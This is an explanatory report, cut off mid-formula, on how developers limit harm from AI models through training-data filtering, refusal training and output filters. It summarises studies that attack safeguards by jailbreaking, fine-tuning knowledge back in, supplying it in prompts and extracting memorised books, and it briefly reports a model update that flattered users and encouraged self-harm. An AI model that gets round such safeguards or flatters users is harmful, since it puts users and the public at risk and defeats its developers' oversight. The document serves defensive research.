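# Training-data controls, explainable model design and output management: how companies try to limit harm from AI models, and how well it works

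## The three kinds of measure and how to judge whether they work

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from examples instead of hand-written rules. A language model learns from a very large amount of text and produces new text. An image generator does something similar with pictures, and a credit-scoring model learns from past loans which applicants tend to repay. All of them can do harm. A language model may give usable instructions to someone planning a poisoning or repeat a stranger's private details, an image generator may produce sexual pictures of a real person, and a bank's model may reject an applicant for reasons nobody at the bank can work out.

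Companies that build or use AI models try to limit harm at three points. Data controls govern what a model learns from. Design measures change the model itself, and include attempts to build models whose reasons people can read. Output controls govern what goes into and comes out of the model once people are using it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides safeguards in much the same way. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour and staging access to the model among the code's example safeguards.

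### From raw data to daily use

Developers of a large model start by gathering text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. They then clean the data, remove duplicates and sort it. Most data controls apply at this stage. A company may filter out pages about nerve agents before training, leave out books it has no licence for, or record where each batch of data came from (its provenance).

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning, comes next. The model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,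 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may discover only at the end of the run that a data filter worked badly, and may then have to train the model again from scratch, which is expensive. The developer also fixes the model's basic structure before pretraining starts, so a company must decide by then if it wants a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that its structure makes its reasons readable without a second tool.

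In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen set of data. People may rate the model's answers, and training then makes it more likely to give the kind they preferred. Developers usually teach a model to refuse some requests at this stage.

To release the model, the company usually builds it into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Many output controls are part of this surrounding software. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes, here usually allowed and not allowed) may check each request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. While the model is in use, the company can log requests, close the accounts of people who abuse the model, and correct or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

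### Where the lines run

Data controls act on material before the model learns from it. Design measures act on the model's structure or parameters. Output controls leave the parameters unchanged and act on the requests sent to the model and the responses it produces. A rough test for telling output controls from the other two is whether the measure would still have an effect if an outsider copied the parameters to their own computer. A filter on requests would not, because it runs on the company's machines. The effects of data controls and design measures would remain in the copy, though the outsider may be able to undo them.

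Training a model to refuse requests is hard to classify. It uses data, in the form of example conversations where the right answer is a refusal, to control the model's output. It counts as a design measure because it changes the model's parameters. This classification matters in practice, since an engineer can tighten a request filter without changing the model, whereas changing what a model refuses generally takes another round of training.

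Refusal training also doesn't remove harmful knowledge from the model. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, treat it separately from the removal of harmful knowledge from pretraining data. A model that has learned to refuse may still contain harmful information, which a user can extract with wording that gets past the refusal (a jailbreak). The same jailbreak should extract much less from a model that was never trained on that information. How much less is uncertain, since models can infer things that their training data never stated explicitly. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data.

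### Hosted models and open weights

Most output controls depend on the model running on its maker's computers. With hosted access, users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and every request and answer passes through equipment the maker controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

A company that publishes a model's weights loses its output controls. Whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use any filter, and Casper and colleagues describe external filters as trivial to disable. The company can't see requests, close accounts or recall copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference recall makes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI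 can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Data controls still work after a model's weights are released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a later user cannot switch an ability back on if the model never acquired it. Refusal training also stays in the released weights, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experimental study of data filtering, found that models pretrained on filtered data were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Tse and colleagues are not quite consistent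 about which measures last after release. They call safety training the only mitigation that still applies, but later rank data filtering among the most durable defences, which fits the evidence better.

Leaving knowledge out of the training data gives durable but not permanent protection. Someone with enough data can train the missing knowledge back in, or supply it in the request or through a search tool. The maker of an open-weight model can also publish a filter alongside the weights, though users can choose not to run it. Tse and colleagues still expect such a filter to prevent some accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give companies that host the model something to build on.

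### Technical and organisational measures

At each of the three points, a company can use technical or organisational measures. A technical measure works in the software or the model, such as a filter that blocks a request. An organisational measure works through people and rules, such as a contract, a requirement that a manager approve each new dataset, or a procedure for passing an alarming conversation to senior staff. Casper and colleagues count a safeguard as technical only if it uses methods from machine-learning research, which would leave out a cap on requests per hour, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, classes that cap as a technical tool. The OECD's usage is more practical for a company, which needs to know whether a safeguard depends on someone remembering to act.

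| Kind | Technical example | Organisational example | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data controls | Filtering dangerous documents out of the training set | Licences, provenance records, approval of new datasets | The effect remains and is costly to reverse |
| Design measures | Refusal training, a readable model structure | Review of a design before training starts | The effect remains, but refusal training is easy to strip out |
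| Output controls | Filters, rate limits, fixed responses | Staff review, escalation, account closures | The maker loses them; whoever hosts the model can add others |

### What the OECD asks of companies

In February 2026 the OECD published its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its six steps run from writing responsible conduct into company policy to providing a remedy for people the company has harmed. The guidance is meant for firms that build or use AI systems and for suppliers of data, hardware and finance.

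Step 3 is about stopping, preventing and mitigating harm. For the firms that build and run AI systems, the OECD sorts the possible actions into four groups:

- Responsible sourcing and use of data, which includes checking for wrong labels and unrepresentative samples and protecting privacy during collection.
- Transparency, explainability and traceability. People should know that AI is involved and understand an outcome well enough to challenge it, and auditors should have a record of the data, code and processes behind the system.
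- Security and robustness, with deliberate test attacks, protection of the weights, and a way to shut down a system that misbehaves.
- Responsible deployment, which covers gradual release, monitoring and guardrails.

Sourcing corresponds to data controls, explainability largely to design, and deployment to output controls, while security applies to all three. The OECD is most specific about deployment. Rate limiting caps the number of outputs one user can generate. Content filters return a blank response to potentially unsafe inputs. Hardcoded responses are safe texts, written in advance, that given inputs trigger. For organisations, the OECD suggests codes of conduct, human rights training for staff, and licences that let the owner pursue people who break the terms, though it concedes that such licences may be hard to enforce for downloadable systems. It also recommends a response plan,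 written before deployment, that specifies who is on the response team and which decisions software may make without a person.

OECD Watch, which campaigned with civil-society groups and unions for a stronger text, called the OECD's guidance disappointing. It mainly objects that the guidance does not list the harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or illustrate them at any length. It adds that the guidance leaves out governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI, and only hints at gaps in other AI laws and standards, especially on consulting affected people and on remedy. It still finds the guidance useful because it applies the OECD's six steps to AI and covers companies that use AI as well as those that make it. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, was harsher. In *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity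 for workers*, its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, dismissed the guidance as little more than a collection of widely available information.

The OECD deliberately chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that its guidance would not become outdated. Critics somewhat overstate their case against it. TUAC, for example, objects that the guidance ignores the use of AI against freedom of association, yet one of the OECD's worked scenarios has a company using AI surveillance to identify and dismiss employees who are organising a union. TUAC is still partly right, because the scenario is meant to illustrate degrees of responsibility and the OECD attaches no particular safeguard to it. This matters for measuring results because a company can't measure whether it is preventing a harm it has not named.

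### How to tell whether a measure works

A company could adopt every measure on the OECD's list and still not know whether anyone was safer. The harm a measure prevents is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, so researchers use substitutes such as tests of a model's abilities or the share of staged attacks that fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses is limited and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

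The Chinese developer Moonshot provided an unusually direct comparison in October 2026. Before the open release of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, and it also tested a version trained without those cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%, a modest reduction. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which solved 33.3%, but it did not exceed the best freely available model, since a rival open model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7%. All three comparisons are legitimate, though none counts actual break-ins, and a company can make the same safeguard look strong or weak by choosing among them.

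A false positive is harmless material that a filter flags, and a false negative is harmful material that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the filter flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of all harmful items that it misses. A company cannot calculate from these rates alone what share of the flagged items is harmful, because that also depends on how common harmful items are.

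Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and that 100 of them, or one in 100,000, are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example, one day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 10,000 | 10,095 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

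Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful (95 out of 10,095), although the filter is right about 99.9% of the harmless requests. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Catching every harmful request would barely help, because only 100 of 10,100 flags would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000 for even half of the flags to be correct. But if the same filter ran on a stream where one request in ten is harmful, such as requests from accounts already under suspicion, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

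Whether 10,000 false alarms a day is too many depends on what follows a flag. If the user just gets a refusal and rewords the question, annoying one person in a thousand may be acceptable. Closing accounts because of such flags would be indefensible. If staff read every flagged request at two minutes each, the company needs about 42 people working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time on harmless messages. Data filters have the same problem, since even a low error rate can remove many useful documents. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% as much computing power as the training run itself but also threw out many harmless documents.

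An assessment should count those lost documents as a drawback, along with the computing power, delay and staff time a measure requires. Some drawbacks are harder to see. Bengio and colleagues note that the coding skill that makes a model valuable to programmers also makes it useful for cyberattacks, so making it less useful to attackers can make it less useful to programmers. The OECD warns that requiring explainability may lower accuracy if it forces designers to use only as many variables as a person can follow.

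Resistance to deliberate attack has to be tested separately, because error rates from ordinary traffic describe people who are not trying to beat the filter. An attacker looks for inputs on which the filter fails and can try again after each failure. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that skilled attackers still got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure, so a safeguard that stops 93% of single attacks can still fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. Developers respond by stacking several safeguards, which helps to the extent that the layers fail on different attacks. With an open-weight model, the attacker can retrain the model instead of searching for a prompt that works, so testers measure how much retraining it takes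 to break a safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

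## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Filtering for capability means removing material from a model's training data so that the finished model lacks a particular ability. For example, a developer might leave out papers on how viruses become more contagious so that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon. Companies also remove private and illegal material from training data, but mainly to protect the people it concerns.

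Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training that tries to erase or scramble that knowledge in the parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step adjusts the parameters once, after a small batch of examples). One possible reason, which *Deep Ignorance* quotes from earlier research by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying ability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top, which more fine-tuning can remove.

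### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, Stephen Casper of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and their colleagues tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant even after someone tampered with it. They studied only "proxy" knowledge in biology, meaning facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but tend to go along with knowing how to make a biological weapon.

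Their filter begins with a keyword search, which takes hardly any computing power. A language model drew up the keywords from about 24,000 biology documents that other researchers had collected as examples of what a safe model should not know. A training document with fewer than two of the keywords passes without further checks, and about 92% of documents passed this way.

The remaining documents go to a classifier, since a word such as "pathogen" appears in school textbooks as well as in weapons research. The classifier is a small language model that the team trained on nearly 200,000 documents, including expert-labelled examples of dangerous and ordinary biology. It estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter drops those that score above a set threshold. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model, and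 the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

For the first 500 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of a word), both filtered models in the main comparison used a cruder filter without the classifier. It removed every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which included more specialised material, one model still had only the keyword filter, which removed 9.36% of documents. The other used both the keyword search and the classifier, which together removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. The team chose to risk removing too much rather than leave dangerous text in. The results are therefore better evidence of what thorough removal can achieve than of how a precise filter would perform.

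The team trained each model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. All three models had the same structure, and the team repeated some documents in the filtered models' training data to keep the token totals equal, so differences in their scores should come from the data. The models were weak even for their size because, to save computing power, the team trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer half of the questions on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of the proxy knowledge.

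That test was a poor measure of knowledge, because someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%, almost as much as the unfiltered model. The team made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

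The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models that had gone through the best existing unlearning method. The team found no loss of ability on general tests outside biology.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

To imitate an attacker who has downloaded the weights, the team fine-tuned the models on the 24,000 documents it had drawn the keywords from. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models had learned some of the missing biology but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

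The difference between filtering and unlearning was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Companies often train an open-weight model further on their own documents without meaning to weaken its safeguards. When the team fine-tuned its models on encyclopedia articles, the unlearning method quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. Filtering therefore protects against accidental damage as well as deliberate attack.

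But 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. The team puts more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The WMDP tests and datasets are fairly harmless, yet they cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous documents should be harder to assemble. It is unknown how good those documents would have to be for an attack to succeed.

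The filter failed when the team put the missing knowledge into the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data answered well when given the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training. This is a serious gap, because many AI products can search the web and put what they find into the prompt.

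Adding a second defence, circuit breaking, partly fixed this weakness. This unlearning method, which the team had used for comparison, trains small additions to the model so that harmful text no longer sets off its usual pattern of internal activity, while harmless text still does. The treated model has trouble using dangerous biology even when the prompt contains the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also made the models harder to break with prompts full of worked examples or by directly manipulating their internal activity. But an attacker could still defeat the combination by fine-tuning the model and then supplying the dangerous information in the prompt.

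| Attack in *Deep Ignorance* | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology documents | Largely holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Holds, perhaps slightly better than filtering alone |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The team also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false information. It had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This brought no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

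### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a filtering study in 2025 for which it trained classifiers to find documents relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite it alongside *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that removing such documents is effective and hard to reverse. Rathi works at Anthropic, but O'Brien, who doesn't, also noted that the two teams reached the same broad conclusion by different methods.

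Casper and colleagues report that a 2025 study found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Because other results were more encouraging, they conclude that success may depend on how a developer filters the data. They can't say which details matter, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering. *Deep Ignorance* likewise notes that several leading companies mention filtering for harmful content, but none of them explains precisely what it removed or how it checked the effect.

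How well filtering works may depend partly on the size of the topic. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering tends to work when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, but has failed for some narrower scientific topics. They don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a narrow topic shares most of its facts and vocabulary with neighbouring topics that stay in the data.

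### Why removing tokens can cost less than removing documents

Dangerous passages often sit inside useful documents. Suppose ten 1,000-token articles each contain 30 dangerous tokens. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard all 10,000 tokens or leave the 300 dangerous ones in. Filtering individual tokens can remove those 300 and keep the other 9,700.

Short passages are worth removing because models learn from them. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned some basic French even though it was trained on English documents, only a few of which contained fragments of French. A document filter strict enough to catch every fragment would also remove a lot of English text.

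Rathi and Radford tested both kinds of filter on medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to know as little medicine as possible while keeping related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which the researchers then handled by either loss masking or removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens as context, but training does not adjust its parameters to predict them. Removal replaces the tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the text.

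To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. They measured how well each model predicted medical and biological articles. Whenever the two methods worsened predictions of medical articles equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biological articles less.

They also trained models of increasing size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured how much computing power an unfiltered model needed to match each filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Larger filtered models still learned more medicine than smaller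 ones, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical text, and doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing power to restore the knowledge. Token filtering also did better in tests closer to real use, but by smaller margins. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical examinations. Their free-form answers to ordinary health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering was about ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, roughly the advantage that *Deep Ignorance* found for document filtering.

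Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because the classifier has to judge every word in context. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers that use a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. They also found that a poor classifier can still be useful if the developer sets it to flag more text and trains the model for longer. But flagging more text also means losing more harmless text, and token filtering was supposed to reduce that loss.

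### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model. According to figures that Constantin reported, filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model failed twice as many tasks as it would have without filtering, but it kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, K3.

Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes how Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training (a late phase that uses more selective data) and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning (where a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds). Moonshot removed the security material from both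 stages. It kept the general coding tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The timing of the cuts may explain part of the modest result. The Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which means that Moonshot trained an existing model further. The cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor test of whether thorough filtering from the start would work for hacking knowledge.

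Moonshot's test is demanding. It uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model has three attempts to take control of the program. But Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't repeat it or see whether the tasks favour one version of the model.

The company says it doesn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and defends releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it remains behind closed models that have been on the market for at least three months. It does not claim that the model is harmless. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) broadly supports the company's comparison. On three simulated computer networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released four months earlier,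 in June 2026.

AISI also found that no open-weight model had reached this level before. In Moonshot's own test, however, an open model from DeepSeek scored higher than K3.1 Pro. The results may differ because AISI's exercises involve long attacks on whole networks, while Moonshot's involve single programs. Either way, the filtered model gave anyone who downloaded it more ability to attack networks than earlier open-weight models had. AISI did not compare it with the unfiltered version, so its results don't measure how much the filter helped.

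### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work less well for controlling how a model behaves than for limiting what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* discusses work by two research groups that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien's team tested variants of one of these models and found that filtering had not made them consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

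The team hypothesises that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. On this account, rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on such facts and can arise from almost any text. A model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The hypothesis fits the evidence from both kinds of experiment.

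Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and found that those that had gone through token filtering for medical content followed this training more reliably than an unfiltered model did. A company should therefore be able to filter out a dangerous subject and still teach the model to decline questions about it.

Training a model on text about AI also affects how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' intentions. More of this text made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI made them behave better. Developers therefore have a reason to consider which stories and articles about AI they train on, even when the text contains no dangerous information.

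### Can anyone misuse what a model never learned?

The case for filtering rests on a simple thought: nobody can get dangerous knowledge out of a model that doesn't have it. As an argument that such a model is safe to release, it needs four premises:

1. A developer can remove the dangerous knowledge without removing much of what legitimate users need.
2. The model can't work out the missing knowledge from what remains.
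3. Nobody supplies the missing knowledge later, through further training or in a prompt.
4. Knowledge is the main thing that an attacker would get from the model.

If all four hold, a filtered model gives an attacker little help. None of them holds everywhere.

Separating dangerous from useful knowledge looks feasible in parts of biology. *Deep Ignorance* removed the targeted knowledge without measurable harm to the models' knowledge of other subjects, although the models were small and the standard tests could miss subtler losses. Rathi and Radford compare filters by how much biology knowledge a model loses when each filter removes the same amount of medical knowledge, which suggests that filtering somewhat weakens knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

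Separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge is much harder in computer security. A programmer fixing a flaw has to find it and understand how an intruder could use it, which is also what the intruder needs to know. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list attack and defence in computing as an open problem for filtering. Moonshot's figures also suggest that filtering is difficult here. Even without the security material, the additional training raised the score on the hacking test from K3's 33.3% to 81%. General coding skill may account for most of that rise, but the filter may also have missed relevant material, or the training may have drawn out knowledge that K3 already had. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, and only the first would mean that a better filter could not help.

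Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. If so, a filter that succeeded in removing a model's ability to find flaws would also deprive defenders of it.

The least tested danger is that a model could reconstruct the filtered information from general knowledge. A model that knows ordinary chemistry and reasons well might derive what the filter removed, as a good chemist can work out things that aren't in textbooks. A developer could prevent this only by removing the underlying science or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would make the model far less useful to most people. The *Deep Ignorance* models don't show how likely such reconstruction is, because they were too weak to derive much and the tests mainly measured factual knowledge.

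It is also unclear whether larger models make this problem better or worse. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they tested models of only up to 1.8 billion parameters and mostly measured how well the models predicted text. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many. Larger models can also learn more from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether they will need more extensive filtering. A model that recalls much less about a subject could still use reasoning to work out the few facts that an attacker wants.

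Filtering relies on nobody supplying the knowledge later, but a determined attacker with open weights can supply it through further training. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering increases the training needed from a few hundred steps to more than 10,000, and that the attacker needs suitable documents. That would stop casual abusers and perhaps many serious ones, but hardly a state or a well-funded group with its own experts. When the material is easy to find, the attacker can simply put it in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

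*Deep Ignorance* (2025) played down this last weakness, arguing in a footnote that a filtered model with a search tool would offer limited help because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This assumes that an attacker mainly wants knowledge, which was reasonable for chatbots that mostly answered questions but is a poor fit for AI agents, which can search, plan, write programs and run experiments on a computer for hours at a time. Someone who already has the right documents may still lack the time and skill to act on them, and an agent can supply both.

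O'Brien came to the same conclusion about his own work. In autumn 2026 he wrote that *Deep Ignorance* had probably been too optimistic. He thought he should have presented it as a warning, because filtering does stop a model from learning something but is not enough to make open weights safe. He said he had given too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025. He also offered himself as a counterexample to the old footnote, because he knows how to program and agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously.

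The original paper had already reported that filtering failed when the model was supplied with the relevant text, and that a combined attack succeeded. The experimental results are the same, but O'Brien has changed his mind about how much those failures matter. He now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models become more capable. He wants developers of open-weight models to put substantial money into tamper-resistant methods that would also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in a prompt. He thinks the science for this doesn't exist yet, so spending more on known techniques won't solve the problem. He also worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and cites Moonshot as a company whose headline claim sounds better than its results.

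These objections are weaker for a hosted model, because outsiders can't freely retrain it and the company can filter requests and answers as well as training data. *Deep Ignorance* also describes a use for the main weakness. A company could train a model without the dangerous biology, keep the relevant papers in a separate database, and let the model read them only when it is serving vetted users, such as vaccine researchers.

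## Personal, copyrighted and illegal material in training data

Developers remove weapons knowledge from training data because of what a user might do with it. With private details, pirated books and images of child abuse, a company can also wrong someone just by copying the material into a dataset. If the model then memorises the material, users may be able to extract it. A company therefore has to control both what it collects and what the model retains, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

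### Memorisation and extraction

A model memorises training text or images when it stores them closely enough to reproduce them. Extraction means getting the model to produce the stored material. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses the difference because a model may have memorised passages that nobody has managed to extract. Researchers still measure memorisation mostly through extraction, since they can't read the stored text directly from the parameters.

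A short match between a model's output and its training data is weak evidence that the model memorized the text, because two writers will sometimes use the same five words by chance. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 37 words). In the standard test, they give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50.

Learning a fact or a style from a text is different from memorizing its wording. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model wrote a scene with the novel's characters and its pale figure stepping out of the trees. It had plainly learned the plot, but none of its text matched the novel for long enough to count as extraction, so the researchers recorded 0%.

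This standard works better for books than for personal data, because a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens and a model can disclose one without reproducing any document. A low score on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't disclose personal details.

### Why repetition matters

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the next token in the text more probable. A passage that occurs once moves them slightly, and the rest of the data soon moves them elsewhere, but one that occurs hundreds of times moves them in the same direction each time. Web text contains many such repeated passages, including licence terms, famous quotations and news stories that many sites reprint.

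For *Hubble* (2025), researchers trained models on data into which they had inserted passages a controlled number of times. With as few as four copies of a passage, the models began to prefer its wording to a paraphrase. This is a much weaker effect than reciting the passage, but it shows that the models had retained some trace of the wording.

To remove duplicates, a program computes a short fingerprint for each document or passage. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so the program can keep one copy and discard the others without comparing every pair word by word. For near-duplicates, it counts the short word sequences that two documents share and drops one document if the overlap is too large. Near-duplicates matter because models can piece a passage together from partly overlapping versions, according to research that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys.

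Even when duplicate removal works perfectly, it can leave personal data repeated, because the same address can appear in many otherwise unrelated documents. Developers also repeat some documents on purpose so that the model will learn more from good sources. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) says the model's training mixture could include one document up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three.

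In 2022 Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation was more common than people had believed, and predicted that it would probably increase as models grew unless developers acted. Google has since measured falling rates of memorisation across successive versions of its Gemma models, and credits changes in how it trains them.

Even when average memorisation falls, a model can still memorise some works almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences in a large collection of books. Yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

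### Differential privacy

Removing duplicates from training data makes a model less likely to memorise material, but does not rule memorisation out. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single item in the training data has much influence on the finished model.

Training involves random choices, so one dataset can lead to many different models. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one item. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a particular phone number. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

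Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding the item can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny extra probability δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and with both numbers at zero the item would have no effect at all.

Google's VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a one-in-a-million chance without a given sequence in the training data has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance with it.

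Developers achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples:

1. The program works out separately how each example would change the parameters.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, which is called clipping. No example can then pull harder than the limit allows.
3. It adds up the clipped changes and adds random noise, scaled to the limit, to hide whether any one example was in the batch.
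4. It updates the parameters and keeps a running account of how much privacy the training has used up.

If gᵢ is the change from example i, C the limit and B the batch size, the update is

(1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

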